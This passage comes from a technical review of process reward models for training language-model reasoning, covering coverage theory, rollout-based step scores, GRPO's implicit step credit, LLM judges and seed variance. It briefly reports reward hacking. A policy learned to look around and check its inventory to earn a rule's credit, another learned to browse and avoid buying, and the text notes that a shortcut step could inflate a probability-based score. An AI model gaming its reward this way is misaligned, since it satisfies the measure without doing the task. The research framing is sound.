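$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s_h,\,a_h} \frac{\text{how often } \pi \text{ takes step } a_h \text{ in state } s_h}{\text{how often the data do}}.$$

In the worst case, an algorithm with true step labels also needs a number of solutions proportional to this coefficient. Learning from answer labels therefore multiplies the data needed by at most a polynomial in H. That factor can still be large, since keeping the error fixed takes data proportional to H³, which is 64,000 when H is 40. Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to later work.

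The proof has to deal with errors that cancel within a solution. Suppose the estimated rewards are 0.5 too high on one route to a state and 0.5 too low on another. To cancel both errors, the estimated rewards after that state would have to be too low for solutions that took the first route and too high for those that took the second. But those rewards depend only on the state and what follows it, so they can't cancel both. The estimated totals for some solutions in the data will therefore be wrong, and the fit will correct them.

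This argument works only if different routes can lead to the same state, which doesn't happen in text. Suppose a solution consists of forty choices between two options, the data were generated by choosing at random, and the policy always picks the first option. If the state records only the current position, as it might for a robot, the policy takes each step at most twice as often as the data do, so C(π) = 2. If the state contains everything written so far, only one random solution in 2⁴⁰ includes the policy's last step, so the coefficient is about a trillion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models working token by token, coverage of steps is essentially coverage of whole solutions. The same coefficient also applies to learning from step labels, so the result doesn't show that PRMs are better, but it no longer guarantees that either kind of label works with a realistic amount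 of data.

The theorem also leaves out exploration, because the data are fixed in advance. If a policy never solves a problem, its attempts contain no successful solution to learn from, and the coefficient for a successful policy is infinite. Step scores might help most in this situation. The analysis also leaves out compute, since it counts solutions but not the work of fitting a model to them. Finally, the theorem assumes that both kinds of label come from the same true reward. A human marker can reject an unsound step in a solution with the right answer, and no number of answer labels would provide that information.

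Lightman and colleagues helped separate these effects by training small scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: step labels from their large PRM, whole-solution labels from the same PRM, and plain answer checks. The PRM's whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than answer checks, which accept some solutions with bad reasoning. Step labels beat both at every amount of data, so catching these false positives explains only part of their advantage. The theorem allows for such a gap, and the experiment tested only selection.

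Jia and colleagues also compared two ways of turning success estimates into step rewards. A policy that maximizes the sum of the changes in another model's expected reward also maximizes the true reward, but a policy that maximizes the sum of the expected rewards themselves may not. Suppose a program's reward is the share of tests it passes, and the first step picks a design. A simple design always passes 60%. A better one can pass every test, but the model used to estimate success achieves this only one time in ten and otherwise passes none. After the first and second steps, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.6 for the simple design, and 0.1 and 1.0 for the better design when the policy carries it out correctly. These add up to 1.2 and 1.1, so the policy would choose the worse program. The sum of the changes is instead 0.4 higher for the better program. The proof supports rewarding progress,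 but it assumes that the policy maximizes the whole sum, whereas Setlur and colleagues credited each step only with its own progress.

### Rollouts from the middle of a solution

Rollouts can score steps during training as well as label them in advance. *VinePPO* (2024) uses them to replace PPO's critic. The current policy writes several completions from a point in the solution, and their average reward is the estimated value of that point. This requires restarting from an intermediate state, which is easy with text but rarely possible in reinforcement learning generally. The method uses no learned scorer, so an empty heading is valued by how often the policy succeeds after writing it. Because the estimates serve as baselines, they don't change which solutions earn the most reward.

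The drawback of using rollouts in place of a critic is that the developer must generate new ones for every batch. Labelling a PRM's training data takes similar rollouts, but only once.

In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) compute step rewards directly from rollouts. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about videos, to write its reasoning in marked steps. The model wrote four continuations from each step, for up to six steps, and the step's score was the share that reached the right answer. Each question had four responses, so scoring took up to 96 continuations per question. The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks together and on VideoMathQA, where the gain was largest.

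| Training | Average accuracy | VideoMathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.30% | 25.20% |
| Imitating step-by-step examples | 53.83% | 23.57% |
| Then answer reward | 57.55% | 27.86% |
| Then answer and rollout rewards | 57.91% | 27.86% |
| Then rollout reward only | 59.72% | 31.67% |

The rollout reward beat the answer reward by 2.2 points on average. This gain must come from rating whole responses more finely, not from crediting individual steps, because the method averages the step scores into one number per response before GRPO computes the advantages. Averaging also reduces noise. If the true chance of success is 0.5, a score from four continuations has a standard error of 0.25, while the average of six such scores has a standard error of about 0.10.

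The finer rating helps little on hard questions because the method replaces any average below 0.5 with a penalty. In the rollout-only run, a bonus for writing more steps then cancels that penalty, so all responses below the threshold get the same reward apart from formatting. Strangely, mixing in the answer reward removed most of the gain. Wu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so chance could explain part of the pattern. They say the main limits are that rollouts take a lot of compute, are noisy and depend on where steps begin and end.

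### The probability of the right answer

A cheaper estimate asks how likely the policy already thinks the right answer is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who are not the group behind Step-GRPO, insert the known answer a* after each step and read off its average log-probability per token:

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k).$$

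A step earns the amount by which it raises this value above its previous best:

$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big).$$

If the log-probability starts at −3.0 and then moves to −2.0, −2.5, −1.9 and −0.2, the four steps earn 1.0, 0, 0.1 and 1.7. The third step raises it by 0.6 but earns only 0.1, because the previous best was −2.0. The rewards add up to the best value minus the starting value, so the policy can't earn more by raising doubts and then settling them. Steps are blocks of roughly equal length, so the policy has less control over where they end.

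Li and colleagues use the measure to shorten reasoning. They penalize correct solutions that are longer than the median correct one in their group, mostly on the steps that contributed least. Wrong solutions receive only the answer signal. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 47.7% to 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, while its average response length fell by 64%, from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 64.2% to 66.8% with about half the tokens.

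Those gains are relative to models without this training. The most accurate competing method for shortening solutions reached 50.9% and 66.7%, so on the larger model the advantage was almost entirely in length. Scoring a known answer should add little compute, because it requires no new completions. But the measure needs a known answer, and it reflects the probability the policy assigns to that answer, so a Miracle Step that simply states the right result would raise it as much as a proof would, or more.

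### The step credit already in GRPO

Plain GRPO gives every token of a solution the same advantage, but solutions in a group often begin with the same words. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved that the update then treats the shared opening as a step and scores it by the average reward of the solutions that start with it.

Suppose three of six solutions share their first line. Two of those three are right, and the other three solutions are all wrong. The average reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so a right solution has an advantage of +1.41 and a wrong one −0.71. The shared line receives a total of 1.41 + 1.41 − 0.71 ≈ 2.12 across its three solutions, an average of 0.71. This is the advantage it would have if its reward were 2/3, the success rate of the solutions that start with it. In effect, those three solutions are rollouts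 from the end of the shared line, obtained without extra sampling.

The proof assumes a single update per batch and equal weight for every token. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Sullivan and Koller found that only 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions had no shared openings. However, a group passes this test if two solutions start with the same word, so passing doesn't show that step credit is rich. Once a solution differs from all the others, every remaining token gets the plain answer reward. The shared portion grew considerably during training. Still, the result describes what GRPO already does, so it can't show that adding a PRM would be useless.

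Sullivan and Koller consider it a flaw that the update counts a shared opening once for each solution that contains it, which amplifies its reward or penalty. Their λ-GRPO divides by that count. Computing the counts took about ten seconds per training run. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and KL penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
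| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B, none | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B, β = 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 1B, none | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1B, β = 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

Nearly half of the 7.4-point difference in the first row comes from ordinary GRPO losing accuracy, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. Whether the count is a flaw is also debatable. An unbiased estimate of the policy's average reward has to give common openings more weight because they occur more often. Dividing by the count favours rare openings, which may help exploration but changes what the update optimizes.

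### Asking a general model

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, score each step with Jev 1.13, an existing commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. (This is a different group from the one behind ReCode.) After an attempt ends, Jev receives the log and judges whether each step made progress. The algorithm subtracts the average score for the task from each step's score, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to that step's advantage only.

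Adding Jev's scores to GRPO improved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's success rate on ALFWorld, a household text game, and WebShop, a shopping task. The rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar ALFWorld rooms, from 63.7% to 92.9% in unfamiliar ones, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run. In the first iteration on ALFWorld, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from the outcomes in those groups, but Jev could still identify useful moves.

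Several choices behind these results depended on the task. The ALFWorld question specifies which moves count as progress. On WebShop, subtracting a single average from every step's score taught the policy to buy less and browse instead, because an untrained policy buys the wrong products and its purchases score badly. Fan and colleagues therefore had to compare each action with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another. They also tried replacing Jev with a rule that credited any valid action that had a new effect. After 60 iterations, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with Jev, in one run each. The policy trained with the rule had learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned credit.

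Jev is still a learned scorer, though it wasn't trained on this task. The policy didn't find a way to exploit it in 150 iterations. Jev's input also includes whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores depend partly on the outcome check. The results may not carry over to written mathematics, where a useless remark is harder to recognize than a repeated search of an empty drawer.

### Gains smaller than the difference between seeds

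Two training runs with the same settings can end differently because of the random seed, which affects the order of the problems and the solutions sampled, among other things. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) show in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* how easily this variation can be mistaken for an effect of process rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about simulated collisions and cite the part of the video that supports each step. Their process rewards came from reference solutions and a frozen copy of the model, so the study didn't test a trained PRM.

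A grounding score measured how well the cited boxes overlapped with the right objects. On the same questions, the run with process rewards scored 0.017 higher than the control run, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.021. This difference is not conclusive, because two control runs with different seeds differed by almost as much. The second seed scored 0.015 higher than the first, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.019. Both intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

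Averaged over two or three seeds, the grounding score was 0.667 with process rewards and 0.660 without, and accuracy was 86.7% with them and 87.0% without. Assigning the process rewards to individual steps at full weight gave the worst result of any variant, with a grounding score of 0.607 and 84.2% accuracy, though in a single run. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy note that so few runs can't rule out a small benefit.

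Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points across the three control seeds, so the problem is more serious for some measures than for others. But much of the evidence on PRMs in mathematics comes from single-run comparisons with differences of one to three points, often on exams with 30 or 40 problems. The ALFWorld gains are much harder to attribute to chance, since they averaged more than 20 points and appeared in all three runs.

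### Evidence for learned scorers

Some of the best evidence for PRMs also dates from 2026. Over three seeds, uPRM beat answer checking with the two policies that stayed stable, and the conditional reward model beat answer checking on the larger benchmarks. Faster training is the more consistent advantage. PURE, PRIME and progress rewards each matched answer-only training with less than half as many training steps or samples, though none of these comparisons includes all the compute the scorer needs.

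PRMs may also discourage shortcuts. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Frameworks Improve Large Language Model Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a group led by Ding Zenghui found that PRMs reduce reliance on superficial patterns compared with models that score only the final result, and that more training data doesn't solve this reliance problem. The announcement gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect is or whether the policies later exploited the PRMs.

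Most of the alternatives that use fewer resources can't replace a PRM on tasks without checkable results. Rollouts need a way to grade each completion, the probability method needs the right answer in advance, and GRPO's implicit credit only redistributes the answer reward. A general model could judge the steps of a prose proof, but Fan and colleagues' results come from tasks where the model was given each attempt's outcome.
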